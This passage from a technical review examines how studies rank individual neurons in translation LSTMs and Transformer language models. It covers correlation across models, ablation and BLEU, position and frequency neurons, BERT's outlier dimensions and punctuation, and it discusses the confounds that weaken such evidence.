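If the noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent of the signal and of each other, they add nothing to the covariance. Both standard deviations are 1, so the covariance is also the correlation:

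$$\rho(x,y) = \sqrt{r_1}\,\sqrt{r_2}\;\mathrm{Var}(s) = \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

Position explains 92% of the variance of neuron 464, so another neuron with 92% of its variance explained by position would correlate with it at 0.92. If a property explains only 10% of the variance of any single neuron, two such neurons correlate at 0.10. The property could still be easy to recover from many neurons together, as in the earlier example of frequency spread thinly over 50 dimensions, but MaxCorr and MinCorr are computed from individual neurons, not sums of them.

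The formula assumes that both models encode the signal in linearly related ways. If they don't, the correlation is lower than the formula predicts. For example, the fast counter described earlier, whose hidden value levels off after three words, correlates at only 0.44 with a steady count, although position fully determines both. The formula also treats everything except the signal as independent noise. But two neurons that each hold 10% tense and 90% word identity can correlate almost perfectly if they respond to the same words. Neither LSTM study checked how well these assumptions hold.

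The linearity assumption probably raises the ranking of position neurons. Many of them probably rise or fall steadily through the sentence, which makes them roughly linear functions of one another. Neurons that depend on word identity can differ far more, since two neurons can both depend entirely on the current word and still respond to different words. This may be why neuron 494, with 96% of its variance explained by word identity, ranks only 12th in MinCorr's list. Nine position neurons rank above it, including one with just 60% of its variance explained by position.

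But correlation can also give a high rank to neurons that don't mainly track position. MaxCorr's fourth-ranked neuron responds to several words after "and" or "or", and neither position nor the current word explains much of its variance. Any signal, even a fairly complicated one, can produce a high rank if it dominates one neuron in each of two models.

Ablation provides a separate test, because the fall in BLEU does not depend on how well two neurons correlate. The top-ranked neurons matter by this test, since removing them lowers BLEU far more than removing the bottom ones. The test gives less support to the idea that they matter because they encode position. For each ranking, the table shows how many of the top 20 entries Bau and colleagues label as position. The rankings are for the English–Spanish model they used in the removal experiment, or one like it.

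| Ranking | Position entries in the top 20 | Removed | BLEU lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 4 | top 50 neurons | 15–20 |
| LinReg | 7 | top 50 neurons | 15–20 |
| MinCorr | 13 | top 50 neurons | 15–20 |
| SVCCA | 1 | top 5 directions | 15 |

If position neurons caused most of the damage, removing MinCorr's top neurons should hurt more than removing MaxCorr's. The published ranges show no such difference. Of SVCCA's first five directions, one tracks position, while the others seem to respond to "the", other determiners and conjunctions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ranges are wide and the paper does not list ranks 21 to 50. MinCorr's list also contains all four of MaxCorr's position neurons, and those four might supply all the position information the decoder needs.

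### Scores that count every word equally

BLEU combines the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences, $p_1$ to $p_4$, with a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & c \geq r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c < r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the total length of the system's output and $r$ is that of the reference translations. One wrong word in the middle of a long sentence can break ten matches: the word itself, two pairs, three triples and four longer sequences. A wrong comma breaks as many as a wrong verb, so frequent types of word affect the total most.

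Perplexity also averages over words. Suppose a text of 1,000 words and punctuation marks contains 120 punctuation marks and five month names. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on each punctuation mark, the average loss rises by 0.06 and perplexity by about 6%. For the removal of a month neuron to raise perplexity as much, the loss on each month name would have to rise by 12, which means the model would give the correct month a probability about 160,000 times lower.

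Word frequency can affect the correlation ranking too. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 on one type of word and 0 elsewhere, plus noise with a variance of 0.005. If those words make up 12% of the text, the signal accounts for 95% of the neuron's variance. If they make up 0.5%, it accounts for 50%. By the formula above, equally noisy neurons in two models would correlate at 0.95 for the common type and 0.50 for the rare one. Frequency may therefore make punctuation neurons look more important in both the ranking and the removal test, though neither LSTM study measured its effect.

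One could reply that training normally averages the loss over words too, so a neuron that helps with every comma does help the model with the task it was trained on. BLEU and perplexity are therefore reasonable measures of a neuron's overall contribution, but poor measures of its contribution to meaning, because a wrong "not" may lower BLEU no more than a wrong comma does.

### Is part of the loss a length error?

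Position neurons could affect BLEU through the brevity penalty. Suppose an intact model scores 45, and damage shortens its output to 80% of the reference length without changing the shares of word sequences that match the reference. The penalty is then $e^{1-1.25}$, or 0.78, and the score falls to 35. Shorter output alone would lower the score by 15 points at 71% of the reference length and by 20 points at 63%.

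Output that is too long also loses points, even though BLEU has no separate penalty for it. If a translation is 25% longer than it should be and the extra words match nothing, each n-gram precision falls by about a fifth, so a score of 45 drops to about 36.

This kind of error is plausible, given the 2016 finding that translation networks use length-tracking units to produce output of suitable length. But neither Bau and colleagues nor Dalvi and colleagues report the lengths of the damaged translations or the effect of removing the position neurons alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss comes from length.

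Reporting the brevity penalty separately in the position-only test suggested earlier would show whether the output becomes too short. Forcing each translation to the reference length would then show how much of the drop in score remains. If most of the drop disappeared, the position neurons would mainly help the decoder decide when to stop. Otherwise, they would probably also help it choose or order words.

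### What an average can hide

In vision research, a dispute about single units turned on the same kind of averaging. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos's group asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They measured each unit's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

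where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

They then removed units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the resulting rise in loss, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed none. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading, but they had not tested units selective for features, such as a texture, instead of whole classes.

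Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test and also measured the loss of accuracy on each class. One unit in a network that recognizes 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on that class by 50%, which could mean either that accuracy halved or that it fell by 50 percentage points.

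For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1%. Some large drops will always appear by chance when the worst-hit of 365 classes is picked afterwards, but removing random directions did less damage to single classes than removing units.

Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier result that removing more selective units reduces overall accuracy less, but they found that it reduces accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The two papers' measurements therefore agree, and the papers differ mainly in their definitions of importance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some not at all.

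BLEU could hide specialized neurons in the same way. Removing a gender neuron might cause many errors on Spanish nouns but barely change the total score. Similarly, the name-labelling neurons described earlier affected one label and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Neither LSTM study broke down the damage by type of word. Position neurons may rank higher under BLEU because every sentence has positions, while many sentences contain no month name or bracket.

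The damage from removing units can also depend on how a network was trained. Morcos's group trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels were even more fragile. If translation models behave similarly, the loss of 15 to 20 BLEU points partly reflects those particular models and not just what translation requires. The LSTM studies did not compare better and worse models.

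### United Nations text

All 18 of Bau's models were trained on UN documents, as were Dalvi's English–French models. This text is formulaic. Of the first ten sentences of the test set, which Bau and colleagues print, three open with a paragraph number, as in "31 . Recognizes", and two are headings that give the date of a meeting. The last two contain five bracketed years in total, all in the names of resolutions.

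In such text, a word's position helps predict the word. A number at the start is often a paragraph number, and the word two places later is often a verb such as "Recognizes" or "Supports". Dates and brackets are also common, so neurons that track them are more useful to a model. News or conversation might produce a different ranking.

The formulas can make a neuron seem to track position when it doesn't. Suppose every sentence has 30 words, 30% of sentences open with a number, and a neuron is 1 on those opening numbers and 0 elsewhere. Position then explains about 29% of the neuron's variance, even though its value also depends on whether the word is a number. The two leading position neurons score far higher, at 88% and 92%, so this effect alone is unlikely to explain their scores.

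Training the models on different parts of the same corpus rules out neurons that depend on a particular set of sentences, but a UN convention that appears in every part can still produce matching neurons in every model. Cross-model correlation therefore cannot distinguish neurons that translation requires from neurons that reflect how UN documents are written.

Dalvi and colleagues also tested German–English models trained on data from a spoken-language translation campaign. Removing the top neurons again did more damage than removing the bottom ones, so the method is not limited to UN text. But they don't say which neurons ranked highest in those models. The length units found earlier in other networks show that position tracking occurs outside UN documents, but not that it would rank as high.

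A direct test would be to train some models on UN documents and others on talks or news, then compare their neurons on a mixed set of sentences. Position neurons that matched across the two groups would be hard to attribute to the UN format. Neither LSTM study made this comparison.

### When the inputs cause the agreement

Neurons may correlate because of what two inputs have in common rather than anything the models have learned about language. Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022) examined this in an English–German Transformer in *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*. They looked for neurons that keep the same value when a sentence changes form but not meaning.

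They wrote a program to paraphrase sentences from a 2019 translation competition, then filtered the results by hand. This left 1,169 active–passive pairs, such as "She took the book" and "The book was taken by her". Another 114 pairs replaced a clause with a noun phrase, as in "before she arrived" and "before her arrival". They averaged each neuron's values over the words in each sentence because paired sentences can differ in length.

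Many neurons correlated strongly between the two versions. To find out why, the researchers changed what the compared inputs had in common:

| Comparison | What the inputs share | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (ParaCorr) | meaning, most words, similar length | strong for many neurons |
| Random words in place of the originals (PosCorr) | sentence length and positions | strong for many neurons |
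| Same words without position information (TokenCorr) | words | strong for many neurons |
| Unrelated active sentences | active voice | −0.17 to 0.20 |
| Random words without position information | nothing | −0.27 to 0.31 |

Patel and colleagues concluded that similar length and word choice account for most of the strong correlations between paraphrases. Sentences with the same lengths but random words reproduced much of the pattern, and so did the same words without their positions, but sentences that shared only the active voice did not. The researchers show the correlations as heat maps and do not give a single figure for the share that each factor explains.

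They raise the same concern about earlier studies that used correlation, including Bau's. In their Transformer, same-numbered neurons in two separately trained models correlated strongly, although random starting weights should have put similar neurons in different places. This is probably because the Transformer receives position as a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values, which is the same in every model. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the pattern to higher layers. The position effect was missing before the first of these connections.

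An LSTM receives no such pattern and has to compute position from the order of the words, so this explanation doesn't transfer directly. Matching position neurons in two LSTMs show that both networks developed a similar computation. But counting is easy for an LSTM, and even an untrained one starts each sentence from the same state, which may take a few words to settle. Comparing the trained encoders with untrained ones would show how much of the agreement comes from the LSTM's design, but the LSTM studies don't report this comparison.

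Patel and colleagues also ran an ablation test, and its results make ablation a weaker answer to the sceptical case. They ranked neurons by how well they correlated between paraphrases, then set them to zero starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking. On 552 new sentences, removing the top neurons hurt translation more than removing the bottom ones, as in the LSTM studies. But many of the top neurons were also among those most closely tied to position or word identity. So a ranking can pass the ablation test even if its neurons rank high for a reason the researchers didn't intend. The test still supports the view that neurons carrying position and word identity matter for translation.

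The researchers tried to turn passive translations into active ones by shifting neurons from their average values on passive sentences towards their averages on active ones. This moved the output towards the active form, and shifts in random directions worked much less well. The full effect required changing at least half of the encoder's 6,144 neurons, and choosing them at random worked about as well as taking them from the top of the ranking. The opposite change, from active to passive, raised the rate of detected passives on new sentences by at most 0.6%. The model therefore seems to use sentence structure to translate, but in a form that a ranking of single neurons would probably miss.

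## Do Transformer language models have the same kinds of neuron?

A Transformer processes the words of a text in parallel and usually receives each word's position as an input or through attention, so it does not need to count words. Its feed-forward neurons are intermediate values that a layer computes at each word, between two weight matrices, whereas an LSTM's neurons are entries in a state that the network carries from one word to the next.

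An LSTM's hidden state is more like the vector that a Transformer passes from layer to layer at each word than like the Transformer's feed-forward neurons. Most studies of single neurons in Transformers examine feed-forward neurons, but the closest parallel to GloVe's frequency dimensions comes from entries of the layer-to-layer vector.

### Neurons that reappear across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the idea behind MaxCorr to Transformers. They used five versions of GPT-2-small and five of the larger GPT-2-medium, trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and correlated every feed-forward neuron in one model with every feed-forward neuron in the other four models of the same size.

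MaxCorr keeps the best match in any model, whereas Gurnee's group averages the best matches over the four models. They then subtract a baseline:

$$\text{excess}(x_i) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho(x_i, x_j^m) - \max_j \rho(x_i, \tilde{x}_j^m)\Big)$$

Here each $\tilde{x}_j^m$ is a random weighted sum of all the neurons in one layer of model $m$. Together, these sums hold the same information as the neurons. If a neuron matches a random sum as well as it matches any single neuron, then single neurons have no special role in storing that information.

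The baseline matters most for signals that account for much of a layer's variance. Suppose position accounts for 10% of the total variance in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and the rest is independent noise. The best of 4,096 random sums would then correlate with position at about 0.76, so a perfectly matched position neuron would have an excess correlation of only 0.24. If position accounted for 1% of the variance, the baseline would be about 0.33 and the excess 0.67. A neuron can therefore rank first by MaxCorr and still have a low excess correlation.

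Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they acknowledge that the threshold has no principled basis. Few neurons pass it, including in Pythia-160M, a model from another family:

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Share that is universal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 98,304 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

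The researchers suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M has less than a third as many universal neurons as GPT-2-small, even though both models have the same total number of neurons, so size can't be the only reason for the difference.

Neurons in GPT-2-medium generally had similar correlations with their best matches in each of the other models. The highest and lowest of these correlations differed by 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 for universal neurons, so MaxCorr and MinCorr would give fairly similar scores. The two scores differed much more for the tense neuron in Bau's English–Arabic model, where the compared models had different tasks.

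To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then ran several hundred automated tests. Each test used a yes-or-no label, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured the share of a neuron's variance that the label explains. They describe these main families:

| Family | What the neuron responds to |
|---|---|
| Unigram | one particular word or part of a word |
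| Previous token | the token before the current one, for example one containing a comma |
| Position | the token's place in the text the model is reading |
| Syntax | negation, plurals or verb forms |
| Semantic | a topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada |

Unigram neurons were the most common. The researchers don't rank the families or count their members, so their results show that position neurons are among the universal neurons, but not that they rank near the top. The evidence for all these families is correlational.

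The prominence of unigram neurons contrasts with Bau's translation models, where word identity often seemed to be distributed across neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of specialization in OPT, another family of Transformers. The 66-billion-parameter version has 5,351 neurons that each detect a single token or a small group of tokens, usually variants of one word. A model that large can have neurons dedicated to individual words, which would be much harder with the 500 neurons in Bau's encoder layer.

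### When universal neurons emerge, and what removing them costs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT-2-small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the full run). With the same threshold of 0.5, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Gurnee's 4.16%, because they judged each pair of models separately and used only 5 million tokens.

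Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were. Many of the neurons that models share therefore seem to stabilize well before training ends, which helps explain why Bau's group could get a similar ranking by comparing a model with its own earlier checkpoints.

Nandan and colleagues also set neurons to zero. Removing the universal neurons raised the loss and changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing the non-universal ones had little effect. Removing universal neurons in the first layer did the most damage.

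The small effect of removing the non-universal neurons is hard to believe as described. These neurons make up about 94% of the total, so if the researchers removed all of them, as they write, GPT-2 would need hardly any of its feed-forward neurons. Elsewhere they call the comparison group "control" neurons without giving its size. If that group was only as large as the universal one, the small effect would be much less surprising.

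The experiment is still the closest Transformer counterpart to the LSTM removal tests, and it supports the same link between a neuron's agreement across models and its importance. But it doesn't show which kinds of neuron matter. The heavy damage in the first layer could come from losing unigram neurons, which are mostly in the first two layers, or position neurons, which are mostly in the first three. Nandan and colleagues leave removing each kind separately to future work.

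### Position in a window of text

Voita and colleagues searched for position neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A feed-forward neuron in these models outputs either zero or a positive number, so they recorded only whether it was active. They then measured the mutual information between a neuron's activity and the token's position, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

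$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t\log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is how often the neuron is active at position $t$, $f$ is how often it is active overall, and $T$ is the length of the texts, 2,048. The score is zero if the neuron is active equally often at every position. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never active in the second.

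They counted a neuron as positional if its score was above 0.05. A neuron that is on for exactly the first 20 tokens scores 0.055, just above the threshold, and one that is on for only the first five tokens scores 0.017. The threshold therefore excludes neurons that are on only at the very beginning of a text.

Position here is a token's place in a window of 2,048 tokens, which can contain dozens of sentences, whereas in the LSTM translation studies it was a word's place in its sentence. A neuron that turns on at the 500th token therefore does not mark the beginning or end of a sentence. Some possible uses of position in translation, such as deciding when to stop, don't apply to that neuron either.

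In the smaller OPT models, the most common kind of position neuron switches on and off repeatedly as the position increases. Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest model do this very regularly. Their active ranges are shifted copies of one another and together cover every position, and none of the ten is redundant. The eight position neurons in Bau's English–Spanish model may divide the positions among themselves in a similar way, but this was not established.

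The larger OPT models have no such oscillating neurons. Their position neurons respond to position more broadly, for example by being inactive beyond a certain point. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on exact position, although all the OPT models receive it as an input.

They also trained two models with 125 million parameters, one with position information in its input and one without. The model without it still developed strong position neurons, but no oscillating ones. It could infer position because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the number of these grows through the text. So a Transformer that has to infer position can develop position neurons, much like an LSTM, although it infers position differently.

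Oscillating neurons also took a long time to develop. In the version with position information, they were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches and present after 300,000. The ease of counting therefore explains an LSTM's position neurons better than it explains oscillating neurons.

Voita and colleagues found position neurons in models of a wide range of sizes. They did not remove these neurons or rank them against others, so their results do not show how much the models need them.

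### The frequency of the word being read

BERT is a Transformer that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. In its base version, the vector that passes between layers has 768 entries. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that disabling a few of these entries, called "outlier dimensions", does exceptional damage to the model. These dimensions have unusually large scaling weights in most layers, and they appear in all six BERT-type models the paper examined. ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2 have them too, though the effect of disabling them varies.

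Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the removal in BERT after training it further on each task. They disabled a dimension by setting two parameters to zero in every layer, 24 in all out of 110 million. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five training runs, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether a film review is positive:

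| Dimensions disabled | Inference | Question answering | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| Two chosen at random | 84.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| 308 | 81.4 | 88.9 | 90.8 |
| 381 | 73.2 | 80.3 | 87.9 |
| 308 and 381 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 76.0 |

On the inference task, the separate losses add up to 14.4 points, but removing both dimensions together loses 26.1. Each dimension may partly compensate for the loss of the other. The test also replaces values that are probably large in normal use with zeros, so some of the drop may come from the effect of these unusual inputs (spoofing) rather than from the missing information.

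Puccetti and colleagues then compared the size of these two entries with how common each token was in text like BERT's training data, and found a much higher correlation than for random dimensions. Without these two entries, the model also filled in common words more often and rare words less often. As with GloVe, researchers first identified a couple of dimensions through ablation and later found their connection with frequency.

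BERT also resembles GloVe in how it responds to retraining. Kovaleva's group found that BERT recovers fully if researchers remove the dimensions before training it further on a task, rather than afterwards.

It is less clear whether these dimensions matter because they track word frequency. Dimension 381 correlates most strongly with frequency in layers 4 to 6, and removing it from those layers does the most harm. Dimension 308 correlates most strongly with frequency in the early layers, but removing it from the last layers harms BERT's word predictions most.

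To test for a causal link, Puccetti's group trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. In the first, a separator followed every sentence. In the second, the separator appeared only after every 256 tokens, which made it about ten times rarer. The third kept the separator after every sentence but replaced many common words with random rare ones. The table shows accuracy on the inference task:

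| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Separator about ten times rarer | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Many common words replaced | 76.8 | 74.4 |

The third model lost only 2.4 points, which suggests that word frequency plays a role. But replacing so many words also made the text less coherent and the model worse to begin with, which the researchers acknowledge could explain part of the smaller loss. They think the frequent separator is part of the cause, yet making it rarer increased the damage from the worst dimension. They suggest that a model with only one clear outlier relies on it more heavily.

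Puccetti's group also found outlier dimensions in a Transformer for images. Disabling two of them lowered its accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. The model's input contains no words, so frequency in text can't be the cause of every outlier dimension. In 2021, Ziyang Luo, Artur Kulmizev and Xiaoxi Mao traced similar outliers in BERT to its position information. Puccetti's group thinks the frequency and position explanations may both be partly right.

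Some of BERT's dimensions rank very high by ablation and also correlate with word frequency. The ablation results are strong evidence that BERT depends on these dimensions, but much weaker evidence that it depends on them for information about frequency.

### The frequency of the word to come

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found feed-forward neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M that raise or lower the probability of every possible next token according to how common that token is. GloVe's frequency dimensions instead reflect how common the word each vector represents is.

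Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives each token a score called a logit. Suppose a neuron adds $a$ times the logarithm of a token's frequency $q$ to that token's logit. The new probability is then proportional to

$$p' \propto p\,q^{\,a}$$

where $p$ is the old probability. If $a$ is 0.1 and one token is 10,000 times as common as another, the common token's probability relative to the rare one rises by a factor of $10{,}000^{0.1}$, or about 2.5. A negative $a$ of the same size lowers it by the same factor.

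To find token frequency neurons, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each last-layer neuron at its average value and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding constant the part of the logits along the frequency direction. For example, if the average change were 0.010 in the first test and 0.004 in the second, about 60% of the neuron's effect would depend on frequency. They highlight five neurons whose effect shrank greatly when frequency was held constant. They also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2-small and Pythia-1B.

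Neuron 417 in the last layer (layer 23, counting from zero) makes the model's predictions less confident and closer to the overall frequencies of tokens. Surprisingly, it does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so its predictions move closer to the true frequencies when common tokens become less likely.

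This is ablation evidence, and setting neurons to their mean avoids some of the problems with setting them to zero. It also tests the role of frequency more directly than the BERT and GloVe removals do, because the second test blocks only the frequency part of a neuron's effect. However, the researchers looked for neurons with this effect in the last layer and did not rank all the model's neurons by overall importance, so the result does not show that token frequency neurons are the most important.

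### Punctuation in neurons and in the text

Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons for punctuation too. One is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Another, in GPT-2-medium, lowers the probability that the next token will contain an opening parenthesis. The first finding is based on correlation and the second on the neuron's output weights, which indicate its direct effect on the logits but not how much the model relies on it.

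*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists features for sentence-ending full stops and other boundaries. A feature here is usually a direction in a model's activations, not a single neuron. One label covers commas, periods, parentheses, articles and conjunctions, a mixture similar to the one that activated neurons 139 and 494 in Bau's English–Spanish model. Such labels show that a model distinguishes these boundaries, but they don't rank the features or measure how much removing them would harm the model's performance.

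In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) ablated the whole vector that a layer produces at a full stop or question mark, rather than a single neuron, by setting it to zero. They used GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models they had trained to answer logic questions, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The possible answers were true, false and unknown, and the models were right 93% to 96% of the time before ablation.

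The researchers call punctuation necessary at a layer if accuracy collapses when they zero only the punctuation vectors, and sufficient if accuracy stays high when they zero all the others. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

In GPT-2, much of this effect comes from the question mark. Keeping only its vector was enough in the last five layers, and removing it there lowered accuracy sharply. But the question mark is the last token in prompts like the example, where a model that reads left to right can gather information from the whole prompt. If GPT-2 gives its answer from the last token, its late layers would depend on that token whatever it was. Ending the same questions with a word instead would test this.

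The full stops are more informative because they come earlier. They were necessary in GPT-2's first five layers, but not sufficient. Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a different prompt, then asked about the sentence in that other prompt. DeepSeek gave the answer that fitted the other prompt about 60% of the time at layer 4, compared with about 20% at most other layers. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma. In DeepSeek and GPT-2, the vector at the full stop seems to store some information about the sentence it ends, which is different from a neuron detecting punctuation.

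Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, also found that punctuation tokens hold a good deal of context. They trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. The network did best with vectors from determiners and punctuation, and worst with vectors from nouns.

They then deleted punctuation from the input of four language models with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and by 3.9 points on BABILong, a test with facts hidden in long texts. Deleting common function words such as "the" and "and" lowered accuracy more, by 5.3 points on MMLU and 5.8 on BABILong. When GPT-4o deleted only the function words and punctuation that it judged unnecessary to the meaning, accuracy still fell by 2.4 and 4.5 points.

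Deleting a comma from the text removes its effect on every neuron, including those that have nothing to do with punctuation. It also gives the model sentences unlike most of its training data. The losses therefore show that punctuation in the input helps these models, but they can't be used to rank the neurons that respond to it.
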